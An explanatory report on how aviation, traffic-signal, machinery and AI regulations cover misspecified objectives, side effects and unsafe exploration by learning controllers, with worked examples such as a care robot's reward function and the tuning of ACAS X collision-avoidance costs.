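The conflict monitor is an early example of runtime assurance, in which a simple, separately verified monitor overrides a complex controller that is about to leave safe limits. The conflict monitor acts only after conflicting greens have appeared, but usually before a waiting driver has moved off. Because it checks only the lamps, it works equally well with a fixed timetable and with a policy from reinforcement learning. If a learning controller tried random combinations of greens, the monitor would switch the junction to flashing mode within half a second. Engineers therefore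 have an accepted safeguard against this form of unsafe exploration, and they can test it by creating a conflict on purpose.

The monitor does not act on queues. Suppose a controller minimises total waiting time over the next minute, and one car is waiting on a side road. Letting it out would stop about ten cars on the main road for 15 seconds each, adding 150 seconds of waiting, while leaving it there adds only 60. The controller keeps the main road green, and a minute later the calculation gives the same result. It changes the lights only when three cars are waiting on the side road, because leaving them there would add 180 seconds. Until then the green and red lights are compatible, so the monitor does not intervene, and after several minutes the first driver may decide to cross on red.

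Conventional controllers prevent this with a maximum green time, which starts to run when a detector senses a car on another approach. That limit is a controller setting, so a learned policy that replaces the usual logic has it only if its designers add it.

A queue can also be dangerous because of where it forms. At Fox River Grove, Illinois, in October 1995, a school bus waited at a red light with its rear over a railway crossing, and a commuter train hit it and killed seven students. The crossing was linked to the signal so that the queue could clear before a train came, but the green arrived too late for the bus. The signal showed no conflicting greens for a monitor to detect. The American manual on traffic signals recommends such a link where a crossing lies within 200 feet of a signal, so it partly covers this side effect. The manual sets no general limit on how long traffic on a side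 road may wait.

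## What the rules for aircraft and air traffic control require

An American car maker certifies its own vehicles, but an airliner can't carry passengers until an authority has approved its design. That authority is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States. Both accept the same industry documents as a way to show that a design is safe. These documents describe a chain of evidence that runs from the hazards of the whole aircraft down to single lines of code. Engineers developed this approach for software that people write.

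### From the aircraft to the line of code

ARP4754, from SAE International, describes how to develop an aircraft and its systems, and its companion ARP4761 describes how to analyse hazards. The American standards body RTCA publishes DO-178C, which covers software on board aircraft, and DO-278A, which covers software on the ground, such as the programs that show controllers where aircraft are. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes matching texts.

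The safety assessment begins with a functional hazard assessment. Engineers list what the aircraft must do, for example slow down after landing, and ask what would happen if each function failed, worked badly or started at the wrong moment. They sort these effects into classes by severity. For large aeroplanes, each class has a maximum average probability and leads to an assurance level, which determines how many DO-178C objectives the software must meet.

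| Class of failure | Typical effect | Maximum probability per flight hour | Assurance level | DO-178C objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | loss of the aircraft, many deaths | 1 in a billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | a few serious or fatal injuries, crew close to their limits | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major | much higher workload, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor | slightly higher workload, some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
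| No safety effect | none | no limit | E | 0 |

The figure of one in a billion comes from a rough calculation. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faulty systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to have no more than one such accident per ten million hours. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided this allowance equally among them. The result is ten times stricter than the hardware figure for ASIL D, the highest car safety level.

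Engineers can reach such figures for hardware by duplicating units. If two independent units each fail once in 100,000 hours, both fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. Two copies of a program don't give this protection, because an input that makes one fail makes the other fail too. Testing can't show that software meets such figures either, because by the formula used for cars, T ≥ 3/λ, it would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. DO-178C therefore assigns software no probability of failure and instead sets objectives for how people develop and check it. At level A, someone other than the developer must verify 30 of the 71 objectives.

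Many of the objectives concern tracing requirements to code and tests. Suppose an autothrottle has to add thrust when the aircraft flies too slowly. The team writes this as a high-level requirement and breaks it into low-level ones precise enough to program: read the airspeed, look up the minimum for the current flap setting, and compare the two. It then records which lines of code carry out each requirement and which tests check it. A reviewer can follow these records in both directions to find requirements that have no code and code that no requirement calls for. The team also measures which code the tests have run, and must explain or remove the rest.

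DO-278A applies nearly the same method on the ground, with six levels from AL1, the strictest, to AL6.

### Why a wrong requirement can pass

Tracing compares code with a requirement, so it finds mistakes in the code but can miss mistakes in the requirement. Suppose the autothrottle's table of minimum speeds doesn't account for ice, which raises the speed at which a wing stalls. The code reads the table correctly, and the tester takes the expected result from the same table, so the test passes. It would pass at level A as well as at level D.

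The chain has two defences against such errors. Under ARP4754, engineers should validate their requirements, which means checking that they are correct and complete through review, analysis, modelling, tests and experience with similar aircraft. DO-178C adds a rule for derived requirements, which software engineers introduce themselves and which do not follow from a higher requirement. The engineers must justify these and send them to the team that assesses safety. Both defences depend on somebody recognising the problem, because the records reveal code that has no requirement but not a requirement that is missing.

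In September 1993, control logic that worked as its designers specified contributed to an accident at Warsaw. A Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed in rain with a tailwind. Its ground spoilers, panels that press the aircraft onto its wheels, could rise only if each main landing-gear leg carried at least 6.3 tonnes or the wheels were turning at more than 72 knots. This condition was meant to stop the spoilers from opening in flight. The right wheels touched down first and the left ones nine seconds later, and the wheels did not spin up in time on the wet runway. The spoilers rose late, the aircraft ran off the end of the runway, and two people died.

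Ground software has the same weakness. Fisher and colleagues describe an air traffic program that keeps aircraft apart by grounding them all. Engineers who built it could trace every line of code to the separation requirement. The hazard assessment would not help much, since parked aircraft can't collide in the air and delay alone has no safety effect. The chain thus partly covers misspecified objectives and side effects, chiefly side effects that hurt people or overload the crew. Separate rules limit the noise and emissions of each aircraft type, but they do not stop a traffic program from sending every night flight over the same town.

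### Where a learned model breaks the chain

A small neural network that reads ten measurements, such as speed and height, and computes a thrust setting through two layers of 64 units each has 4,929 parameters. The code that runs it may be only twenty lines long and does little more than multiply and add. Those lines can be traced to a requirement to multiply and add, and one test can execute nearly all of them. But the thrust setting depends on the parameters, and no engineer can point to the ones that add thrust at low speed. Engineers also can't tell from the tracing records whether the network does something that no requirement calls for, which is what tracing is meant to reveal.

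In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) acknowledged that learned behaviour can be "difficult to describe fully through flow-down of requirements". It added that a model's behaviour is inseparable from the data and learning process behind it.

Reinforcement learning adds a further problem. A tester can check whether software meets a requirement, but a reward function only ranks outcomes. Engineers might trace the reward's terms for fuel, delay and separation to requirements and still not know what the trained policy does when the terms conflict, because that depends on their weights. A weight is arguably a derived requirement, since software engineers choose it and it can affect safety. Under DO-178C, the safety team would then have to review it, which is the review that the delivery firm's planner needed. But DO-178C dates from 2011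 and has no provision on reward functions, so this would be an assessor's interpretation.

### EASA's learning assurance

EASA's approach is to assure the learning process, since nobody can trace the result. Its main text on this is *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, the second issue of a concept paper, published in March 2024. The paper is not binding, but until rules exist, applicants can use it to prepare for approval, and EASA can apply it to a project through a Certification Review Item, a document that settles a question for that project.

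Learning assurance is a set of planned steps meant to give enough confidence that engineers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The model must meet its requirements and must also perform well on inputs it was not trained on. Engineers draw the process as a W, which is the usual V with a second dip for the training:

1. Engineers derive requirements for the component that contains the model, and define its operational design domain.
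2. They collect and label data, check that the data are correct and represent the whole domain, and set some aside for the final test.
3. They choose the type of model, the training algorithm and the cost function, and explain how the cost function relates to the performance measures.
4. They train the model and verify it, including how stable its output is when the input changes slightly.
5. They convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer and check that the conversion has preserved its behaviour.
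6. Someone independent checks the data and the learning, and the team tests the component against the requirements it started from.

The explanation of the cost function is an advance on DO-178C because it lets an assessor examine the objective. It is still limited because the applicant also chooses the performance measures. If a landing-order program's cost function counts only delay, and its developers measure only delay, the explanation will be consistent but will not mention noise.

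EASA expects that assessors will sometimes be unable to understand a model well enough. For these cases, the paper's chapter on risk mitigation allows measures such as a monitor on the model's output and a conventional system that takes over. This is runtime assurance, as in the conflict monitor of a traffic signal. EASA also noted that some applicants were turning back towards AI built on explicit knowledge because of aviation's high standards.

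The guidance addresses a wider range of side effects than the car standards do, and it applies to systems that matter for the environment as well as for safety. Its ethics-based assessment includes objectives on environmental impact, societal impact and the risk of de-skilling, according to Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*. A controller who follows a program's advice for years may lose the ability to work without it, and an objective that counts only delay would not capture that loss. EASA asks the applicant to consider such effects, but most have no accepted measure, so they count as partly covered.

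The paper's worked examples include a camera system that guides an aircraft to the runway, developed with the Swiss company Daedalean, and a program that predicts how fast aircraft will climb and descend. In both tasks, each training example has a correct answer, either the runway's position in the picture or the aircraft's actual rate of climb or descent. In reinforcement learning, nobody supplies the correct action. The data come from the policy's own choices during training, so the team can't finish checking them before training starts, although the W assumes it does.

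### The proposal of November 2025

On 10 November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment that would turn learning assurance into formal specifications. It responds to the European Union's AI Act, and EASA expects it to maintain the current level of safety. To see how the process works, suppose a firm wants approval for a program that advises an air traffic controller on what order aircraft should land in.

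The firm must first find out whether the proposal applies. EASA sorts AI by the role left to people. At Level 1 it assists a person, at Level 2 it decides or acts under human oversight, and at Level 3 it operates with little or no human intervention. The landing-order program is at Level 1. According to *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on the drone pilots' blog 120magl, the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 but excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic, systems that learn while operating, and systems with a high safety impact that combine learning and explicit reasoning.

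Whether the proposed rules apply also depends on how the firm trained its program. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that the proposal covers supervised learning and unsupervised learning, in which a model finds patterns in unlabelled data, and that reinforcement learning is to follow later. EASA's own documents are consistent with this. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the new rules, bases the work on Issue 02 of the concept paper, and EASA (2026) listed reinforcement learning among the additional techniques in the proposed Issue 03, released in June.

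If the firm trained its program on recordings of controllers' past decisions, it can continue to the risk assessment, where it rates each hazard from H1 (deaths) to H5 (no impact) and estimates its likelihood. The hazard class and likelihood together determine an assurance level from AL2 to AL6. 120magl gives the example of an automated taxiing system with hazard class H3 and level AL3. The scale probably starts at AL2 because the proposal excludes catastrophic failures.

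The firm must then show that its data represent the conditions in which the program will work. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA lists traceable data, quality controls and independence between data sets. These checks would catch a program trained only on summer traffic but might miss a bad objective. If the training data hold 10,000 landing sequences and 20 of them include an aircraft in an emergency, a program that gets only those 20 wrong still agrees with the controllers 99.8 per cent of the time. Someone has to recognise this problem and give those cases extra weight in the cost function.

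The program must explain its advice in a form the air traffic controller can use, and the controller must be able to override it. Once it is in service, the firm has to track measurable indicators of performance, detect deviations and keep records for investigators. EASA told Halldale that "continuous or online learning during operations is not permitted in certified environments" at this stage. The program must therefore learn offline, and the firm must introduce any new version through a documented change process.

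The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that onboard AI must meet the same standards as any other system, and that systems whose processing people can't understand are unsuitable for safety-critical use. Applied strictly, this position would rule out even the network with 4,929 parameters, since no one can trace its behaviour as DO-178C requires. EASA's proposal would instead allow learned models where a failure would do limited damage, and would require a different kind of evidence.

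### The state of the rules in late 2026

The specifications in NPA 2025-07 are generic, and no aircraft or control centre has to meet them until other rules refer to them. A second proposal, which EASA had planned for 2026, is meant to add those references to the rules for airworthiness, flight operations, air traffic management and other fields. Ryan (2026) reported on 10 September in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the comment period on the first proposal had closed in March, and that EASA's responses and the second proposal were still to come.

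Guidance on reinforcement learning is at an earlier stage. On 3 June 2026, EASA published the proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to Level 3, where the human user may be remote or absent. It took comments until 12 August. Even a final version would remain guidance until EASA extended the formal specifications. Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos, at Delft University of Technology, concluded that the existing framework had no adequate means of compliance for reinforcement learning in air transport operations, and proposed their own certification requirements. A means of compliance is a method the authority accepts for showing that an applicant has met a rule. Without one, an applicant has to negotiate the evidence case by case. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not foresee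 approving any Level 2 system before 2035.

The industry's own standard has also been slow to arrive. A joint group of SAE and EUROCAE, known as G-34 and WG-114, has been writing a document on machine learning, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324, that is meant to do for learned components what DO-178C does for code. The group restricted the first edition to supervised learning that ends before release. EASA described the work as in progress in March 2024, and in November 2025 Waller still listed the group as one of the agency's partners. The paper that EASA gave to the Asian and Pacific authorities in September 2026 refers them to EASA's own documents and cites no finished industry standard.

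The FAA prefers to learn from the applications that companies submit, and it settles new questions in issue papers, each of which records the agreed solution for one project. This lets a company with a modest learned component start without waiting for a general rule, but the next company may not be able to see what the FAA accepted. EASA's Certification Review Items work in much the same way, so the two agencies differ less in practice than they appear to. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, the FAA distinguished learned AI, which no longer changes, from learning AI, which changes in operation, and wanted to treat the two separately.

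### Do frozen models remove unsafe exploration?

Trying an action to see the result cannot improve a frozen model, because its parameters stay the same. If authorities approve only frozen models, it seems to follow that approved aircraft never explore.

Freezing a model while it is in service is mostly right. DO-178C already puts approved software under configuration control, so every version has an identifier and nobody may change it outside a set process. A program that adjusted its own parameters in flight would no longer be the approved version. Freezing also keeps the test evidence valid, because the model that flies is the one the assessor examined, and it lets investigators reproduce the model's decisions after an accident. ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system, also uses a fixed table of advice, which engineers compute before it flies.

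A frozen model can still explore. Many reinforcement learning algorithms produce a policy that gives each action a probability and then draws one at random. The policy keeps doing this in service unless the engineers set it to always take its most probable action, which an assessor can easily check.

A ban on online learning is harder to apply to a model with memory. In 2016 two groups of researchers, one at DeepMind, trained neural networks with memory on many small, similar problems and then fixed the parameters. When such a network had to choose among slot machines with unknown payouts, it tried several and then concentrated on the one that paid best. It had learned how to explore, and it kept its findings in memory while its parameters stayed the same. A flight controller of this type could move a damaged rudder to test how it responds. The designers might well want that, but the movement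 could make things worse. Whether the ban covers such a controller depends on whether the rule defines learning as a change of parameters or a change of behaviour.

Freezing does not affect what happens before approval. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) notes that standard reinforcement learning does not account for the risks of exploration or the safety of intermediate decisions. Developers who train on a real aircraft instead of in a simulator need an experimental certificate in the United States or a permit to fly in the European Union. American rules keep experimental aircraft away from densely populated areas unless the FAA allows otherwise, and limit whom they may carry. A test pilot can often take over, as when learned controllers flew a modified F-16. Like California's permits for cars, these rules partly cover the hazard of unsafe exploration.

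How a model explores during training also affects how it behaves once frozen. If a dangerous kind of gust occurs once in 100,000 approaches, a million simulated approaches will contain about ten, which may be too few for the policy to learn a good response. Developers can simulate such gusts more often if they know about them. If they prevent the system from entering dangerous situations during training, it gets no training in recovering from them.

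When engineers change ordinary software, they trace the changed requirement to the affected code and concentrate their new tests there. They cannot narrow the tests this way for the small network, because retraining it with slightly more data may change all 4,929 parameters. The safe course is to verify the whole model again, which is expensive and discourages frequent updates. In Europe, a design organisation with the necessary approval can itself classify a change as minor and approve it, so it matters a great deal whether a change to a learned model is classified as minor.

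Frequent updates can also bring exploration back at the level of the fleet. If an airline retrains its model each week on data from every flight and installs the new version on all its aircraft, each version is frozen, but the fleet still learns from its own actions, a week late. If the airline installs two versions on different aircraft to see which burns less fuel, it is exploring in the strict sense, with passengers on board. The controlled change process that EASA described to Halldale would put a check between versions. How much that check protects passengers depends on how thoroughly the airline has to test each version and on whether EASA sees the new model before it flies.

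## What the rules for care robots require

Aviation authorities do not let certified systems learn in service, but European machinery law, which covers many care robots, allows learning and limits what the machine may do as a result. These limits have to protect people who are often frail, who touch the robot or sit within its reach, and who may be alone with it. Which rules apply still depends largely on what the maker says the robot is for, so the legal uncertainty that Fisher and colleagues described in 2020 has been only partly resolved.

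### A robot that keeps its user in the chair

Suppose a robot fetches things for an old woman who lives alone. Its reward function gives 1 point for each object it brings her and subtracts 1,000 points if she falls. She gets up ten times a day to fetch something, and each walk carries a 1 in 5,000 chance of a fall. If she does all the walking, the robot loses 2 points a day on average. If the robot brings all ten objects, it earns 10. A policy trained on this reward will bring her things before she stands up.

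After some months her legs are weaker. If the chance of a fall on each walk has doubled, her walking would now reduce the reward by 4 points a day, which favours the chair even more strongly. A bonus of one point per walk would not help, because 10 − 2 is still less than 10. Nothing has malfunctioned, and deliveries and falls, the two figures the firm is likely to watch, both look excellent. But the objective is misspecified, and the side effect is the loss of her strength.

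### ISO 13482

ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), usually cited as ISO 13482, covers three types of robot. A mobile servant robot, like the one above, moves about and handles objects. A physical assistant robot supports the user's own movements, for example as a powered frame worn on the legs. A person carrier robot transports someone. The standard covers only non-medical uses.

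The standard's list of hazards includes batteries, noise, hot surfaces, loss of balance, collisions, awkward postures and mental stress. Designers deal with each hazard in a fixed order. They first try to remove it by changing the design, then add protective measures, and finally inform the user about any remaining risks. For a robot that carries hot tea, they might use a closed cup and a slow arm, add a sensor that stops the robot when someone steps in front of it, and warn the user about loose rugs. The order matters a great deal in care because a user with dementia may not remember a warning.

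The list also includes incorrect decisions by the robot. Designers can make these rarer, for example by improving the camera so that the robot brings the wrong medicine less often, or limit the harm they do, for example by keeping medicines out of its reach. But somebody has to be able to tell which decision was incorrect. Each cup of tea that the robot brings to the chair is a correct delivery, and the harm comes from the total. ISO 13482 therefore only partly covers misspecified objectives. It also partly covers side effects, more widely than the car standards do, because it includes pets and property where appropriate. It has no rules on learning by trial and error, so it doesn't cover unsafe exploration.

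Like the car standards, ISO 13482 is voluntary. In the European Union, however, if the authorities have listed a standard for a law, a maker that follows the standard can presume compliance with the matching parts of that law. The European edition of ISO 13482 has had this status under the old machinery directive.

### The revision, and robots that balance

ISO is replacing the 2014 edition with *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*. It registered the final draft for formal approval in July 2025 but had not published the new edition by June 2026. The new edition covers service robots in homes and businesses and still excludes industrial and medical robots. The draft that went out for comment, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), contained no requirements for carrying people. If the final text doesn't add any, the standard will no longer cover person carriers.

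A robot on a broad base is usually safest when it stops and its motors lose power, but a humanoid or other robot that balances actively falls over without power, perhaps onto the person it was helping. An ISO proposal argued that no standard, published or in preparation, covered industrial mobile robots of this kind. Novanta, which supplies components and is taking part in the drafting, reports in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that work on a standard began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, which would end in mid-2028. By June 2026, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* had reached the committee draft stage.

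It applies only to industrial settings, so a firm that wants to sell a humanoid robot for home use will have to rely on general requirements about stability and stopping, even if the committee finishes on time.

### What the Machinery Regulation allows a robot to learn

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. It replaces a 2006 directive that had no rules on machines that learn. Shops may keep selling machines that manufacturers placed on the market under the directive before 20 January 2027.

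Under the regulation, a control system with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" must not make the machine "perform actions beyond its defined task and movement space", and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times. The maker must prevent the machine from changing its own settings or rules, including while it is learning, in any way that could lead to a hazardous situation. The maker's risk assessment must also include hazards that the maker can foresee from the way the behaviour is intended to evolve.

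This comes closer to a legal rule against unsafe exploration than anything in the car regulations. An accepted way to keep the robot within the permitted space is to put fixed limits on speed, force and area into a separate controller that the learning algorithm cannot alter, like the conflict monitor in a traffic signal. An assessor can test those limits by commanding the robot to exceed them. On the three-step scale, the regulation covers exploration that would take the robot outside its limits.

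The regulation only partly covers exploration within these limits. Suppose a robot helps a man out of his chair eight times a day, and in one lift out of a hundred it tries a new pulling speed. It will make about 29 such trials a year, all within its task and its movement space. Drawing a speed at random does not change the robot's settings or rules either. Only the general duty to design control systems that prevent hazardous situations still applies, and the regulation does not state how much risk a single trial may carry. How much the robot may try also depends on how the maker defines the task, since "assists the resident" permits far more than "pulls upwards at no more than 10 centimetres per second".

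Manufacturers check compliance themselves in most cases. The European Parliament lists six categories of machinery that a third party must assess. Two of them cover machine learning with self-evolving behaviour, but only where it performs a safety function, and in a complete machine the third party assesses only that part. A third party would therefore assess a learned detector that stops a care robot when a person is in the way, while the manufacturer would check the learned policy that decides when to bring tea.

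Intertek (2025) notes that the regulation contains no technical definition of self-evolving behaviour, so it is unclear which systems the term covers. A detector with a frozen model needs no outside assessment if the term means behaviour that changes after sale, but it does need one if the term includes any behaviour that came from training. Intertek, a testing company with a commercial interest in the answer, thinks the term covers much more than many technologists would assume.

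The regulation defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health. The robot that keeps its user seated meets this definition because inactivity wastes the user's muscles. The firm must therefore identify this hazard, estimate its severity and probability, and remove it by design if possible, which in practice means changing the reward function before relying on a leaflet about exercise. On paper, this is a duty to correct a misspecified objective. But the firm carries out the assessment itself, no provision directs it to examine the reward function, and no accepted test shows how much fetching is too much, so the grade is again "partly covered".

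The provisions that deal most directly with people do not help much here. The European Union's ergonomics rules require makers to reduce the operator's discomfort, fatigue and stress to the minimum possible. Taken alone, this favours letting the woman stay in her chair, since sitting is less tiring than walking. Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must also communicate what it is going to do and why. A robot could meet this requirement by saying "I am bringing your tea because you usually have it now", without telling the woman about the effect on her legs.

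### Learning after sale under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains two provisions on high-risk systems that keep learning after sale. Article 15 requires developers to eliminate or reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. The fetching robot would create such a loop if it kept learning at home. It would bring more, the woman would walk less, and the robot would learn from new data in which she hardly walks and needs everything brought to her. Article 43, on approval, requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial.

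The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed when and how these provisions apply. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe. For AI in regulated products, the high-risk rules now apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The omnibus also moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where only a few articles apply, not including Articles 15 and 43.

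In exchange, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements, including Article 15, and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. EUROGIP says the aim is to reorganise the obligations without removing them, and that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. From January 2027 until those requirements apply, makers of learning machines have to meet only the Machinery Regulation's own requirements.

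Article 43 is not on the list of provisions to carry over. The Machinery Regulation has its own definition of a substantial modification, which excludes any change that the maker foresaw or planned. It also excludes changes that require neither new protective devices nor measures to keep the machine stable and strong. If the firm sent out a planned update that made its robot fetch things even more readily, both exclusions would apply. The firm would have planned the change, and protective devices such as a guard rail would not help the woman's legs.

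The future requirements may not apply to this robot in any case, because they cover only high-risk AI, which in machinery mostly means safety components. Under the omnibus, AI that serves only user assistance or convenience is not a safety component unless its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. The fetching policy is user assistance, and that exception may not cover it because it harms the woman while working as designed. ISO 26262 likewise leaves out harm from car systems that work as designed.

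The omnibus also affects exploration before approval, because member states may now let makers test high-risk AI for machinery in real conditions under a plan agreed with the authority. The European Union carried over several conditions from the AI Act's existing rules on such tests, including a time limit, informed consent, qualified supervision and protection for people who are vulnerable because of age or disability. It left out the last condition in the original article, that people can effectively reverse and disregard the system's decisions. Of these conditions, the omitted one most directly concerns irreversible harm by a robot that is learning to lift people, and national authorities would have to add it themselves.

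### When a care robot is a medical device

Medical devices stayed in the part of the AI Act where the high-risk rules apply directly. European law counts a robot as a medical device if its maker's stated purpose is, for example, to treat a disease or to compensate for an injury or disability. American law also depends on intended use. A powered frame that takes some strain off healthy legs is a physical assistant robot under ISO 13482, but a similar frame that lets someone with paralysed legs walk is a medical device. The American Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the first such frame, ReWalk, for home use in 2014. The firm with the fetching robot could probably choose between machinery law, by advertising comfort, and device law, by claiming that the robot compensates for a disability.

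Since the end of 2022, American device law has allowed a maker to include a plan for future changes, called a predetermined change control plan, in its application. Under FDA guidance for AI in devices, the plan should describe the intended changes, set out how the maker will develop and test each one, and assess the benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can introduce these changes without a new application. Any change outside the plan goes through the usual process.

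Suppose a robotic walking aid decides how much of the user's weight to carry. Its plan allows retraining and accepts a new version if users fall no more often than before. A version that carries more weight will probably pass, though the user's legs will do less work. Retraining under this plan keeps any error in the measure of success. But the FDA sees that measure before the first update and can ask for a different one, such as the distance users can walk without the aid. The Dutch proposal of an AI management system for car makers would not guarantee that a regulator sees the measure in advance.

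The European device regulation of 2017 has no comparable plan, so Article 43 of the AI Act will be the nearest equivalent from August 2028. Under the European Union's transitional rule, a maker that has sold at least one unit of a model before that date can keep selling the model without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

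### Robots in private homes

A care home is a workplace, so in Britain a robot there arguably comes under the Health and Safety Executive, which can also investigate accidents. Winfield and Studley (2023), in *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI*, argue that the same robot in a private home is subject to no regulatory oversight, and that no agency is responsible for investigating why it hurt someone. The first claim goes too far if it includes the regulation of design, because the Machinery Regulation expressly protects consumers and earlier law was not limited to factories either. Their point about investigation is stronger, because design rules do not provide for accident investigations in private homes.

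Some home robots may also fall outside machinery law. The EU's Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use that are covered by EU law on electrical or radio equipment. A robot that lifts people would hardly count as a household appliance, but one that tidies, vacuums and brings the post might, and a wireless connection would bring it under the radio law. Under the omnibus, an outside assessment required only because of radio interference does not make a product's AI high-risk. Such a robot could therefore learn in the home without having to meet either the machinery rules on self-evolving behaviour or the AI Act's rules on feedback loops.

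Where the Machinery Regulation applies, software-based safety systems in self-evolving machines must record data on their safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. The records serve only to show an authority, on a reasoned request, that the machine complies. The user's family has no right under the regulation to see them, and they need not include tea deliveries, which are not safety decisions. In a care home, a nurse might notice that a resident has stopped walking to the dining room. The woman who lives alone may have no one to notice such a change, and the firm's figures would show ten deliveries a day and no falls.

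## Proofs about whether the objective is right

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft is about to come too close. A computer derives its advice by minimising a cost function. Outsiders got to judge what the numbers in that function led to, whereas no rule required an outsider to look at the numbers in the fetching robot's reward function. The developers of ACAS X published early costs, changed them repeatedly and took the results to a standards committee, while computer scientists tried to prove that the advice was safe.

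### A cost function for avoiding collisions

Large airliners carry an older system, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), built from hand-written rules. It extends the paths of both aircraft in straight lines, assumes the pilot reacts after five seconds, and picks the gentlest climb or descent that leaves enough room. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that TCAS makes a mid-air collision about 8 times less likely if one aircraft has it, and about 62 times less likely if both have it and both crews respond. But TCAS alerts too often in busy airspace, and engineers find it hard to predict how changing one rule will affect the whole system.

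ACAS X replaces the rules with a table of costs. Its developers described an encounter as a Markov decision process with costs instead of rewards. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos (2011), in *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming*, set out an early research version. Its state has five parts: the other aircraft's relative altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the seconds left until they are closest horizontally, and the advisory on display. On a grid these make about 8.7 million states. There are seven actions, from no advisory to a descent or climb of 2,500 feet per minute. The costs are these:

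| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| Near mid-air collision | 1 |
| Alert | 0.01 |
| Strengthening an advisory | 0.009 |
| Reversing an advisory, for example from climb to descend | 0.01 |
| Each second without an alert | −0.0001 |

A near mid-air collision means that the aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. The computer fills in the table backwards from the moment of closest approach. If J_k(s) is the lowest expected cost from state s with k seconds to go, then

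$$J_k(s)=\min_a\Big[C(s,a)+\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,J_{k-1}(s')\Big]$$

Here C is the cost of taking action a now, and T is the probability that it leads to state s′. Suppose the chance of a near collision is 3 per cent without an alert and 1 per cent with a climb. Not alerting costs 0.03, and the climb costs 0.01 for the alert plus 0.01 for the remaining risk, so the system alerts. If the chance without an alert were 1.5 per cent, it would not alert. These weights count one near collision as equal to a hundred alerts, and Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos wrote that they had chosen the costs "somewhat arbitrarily".

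The computer gets the probabilities from a model of how aircraft and pilots behave, so it avoids unsafe exploration by never trying anything in the air. The method can still produce advice that its designers did not expect. When two aircraft are at nearly the same height, the best action is to wait until it is clear which one will end up higher. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) reports that this surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years.

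### How the designers changed the costs

*Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes how the team went through nine versions of the logic in fifteen months. The team ran each version on more than 100,000 recorded encounters that had set off TCAS in busy American airspace, and on millions of artificial encounters generated from a model of radar data.

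All nine versions were substantially safer than TCAS in these simulations, but the early ones had other faults. The first version reversed its advice nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one encounter it reversed ten times in 21 seconds and did not resolve the conflict. Pilots had said during the development of TCAS that reversals and advice to cross the other aircraft's altitude troubled them. The team increased the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for any further reversal in the same encounter infinite. The first three versions also ordered more climbs and descents than TCAS, so the team increased the penalty for alerts and added a penalty that grew with the difference between the advised vertical speed and the current one.

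In the last version, the chance of a near collision was 1.48 per cent of what it would be with no system, compared with 3.60 per cent for TCAS. Compared with TCAS, disruptive climbs and descents fell by 28 per cent, altitude crossings by 53 per cent, and reversals by 65 or 68 per cent (the paper gives both figures). Strengthened advisories rose by 6 per cent because the new logic starts with the mildest advice that seems safe.

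The team chose the costs in the objective by judging the behaviour they produced. This method reveals only the faults that somebody measures. In the 2012 tests, ACAS X gave 10,363 advisories during approaches to parallel runways and TCAS gave 7,580. The developers had left such approaches out of their model, and they noticed the problem because they could compare the results with TCAS. The developers of the first robot to fetch tea would have no earlier system to compare it with. Later flight tests of ACAS X added pilots' opinions. The team flew 279 scripted encounters, and then nine months of ordinary flying across the United States led to changes in the traffic alerts.

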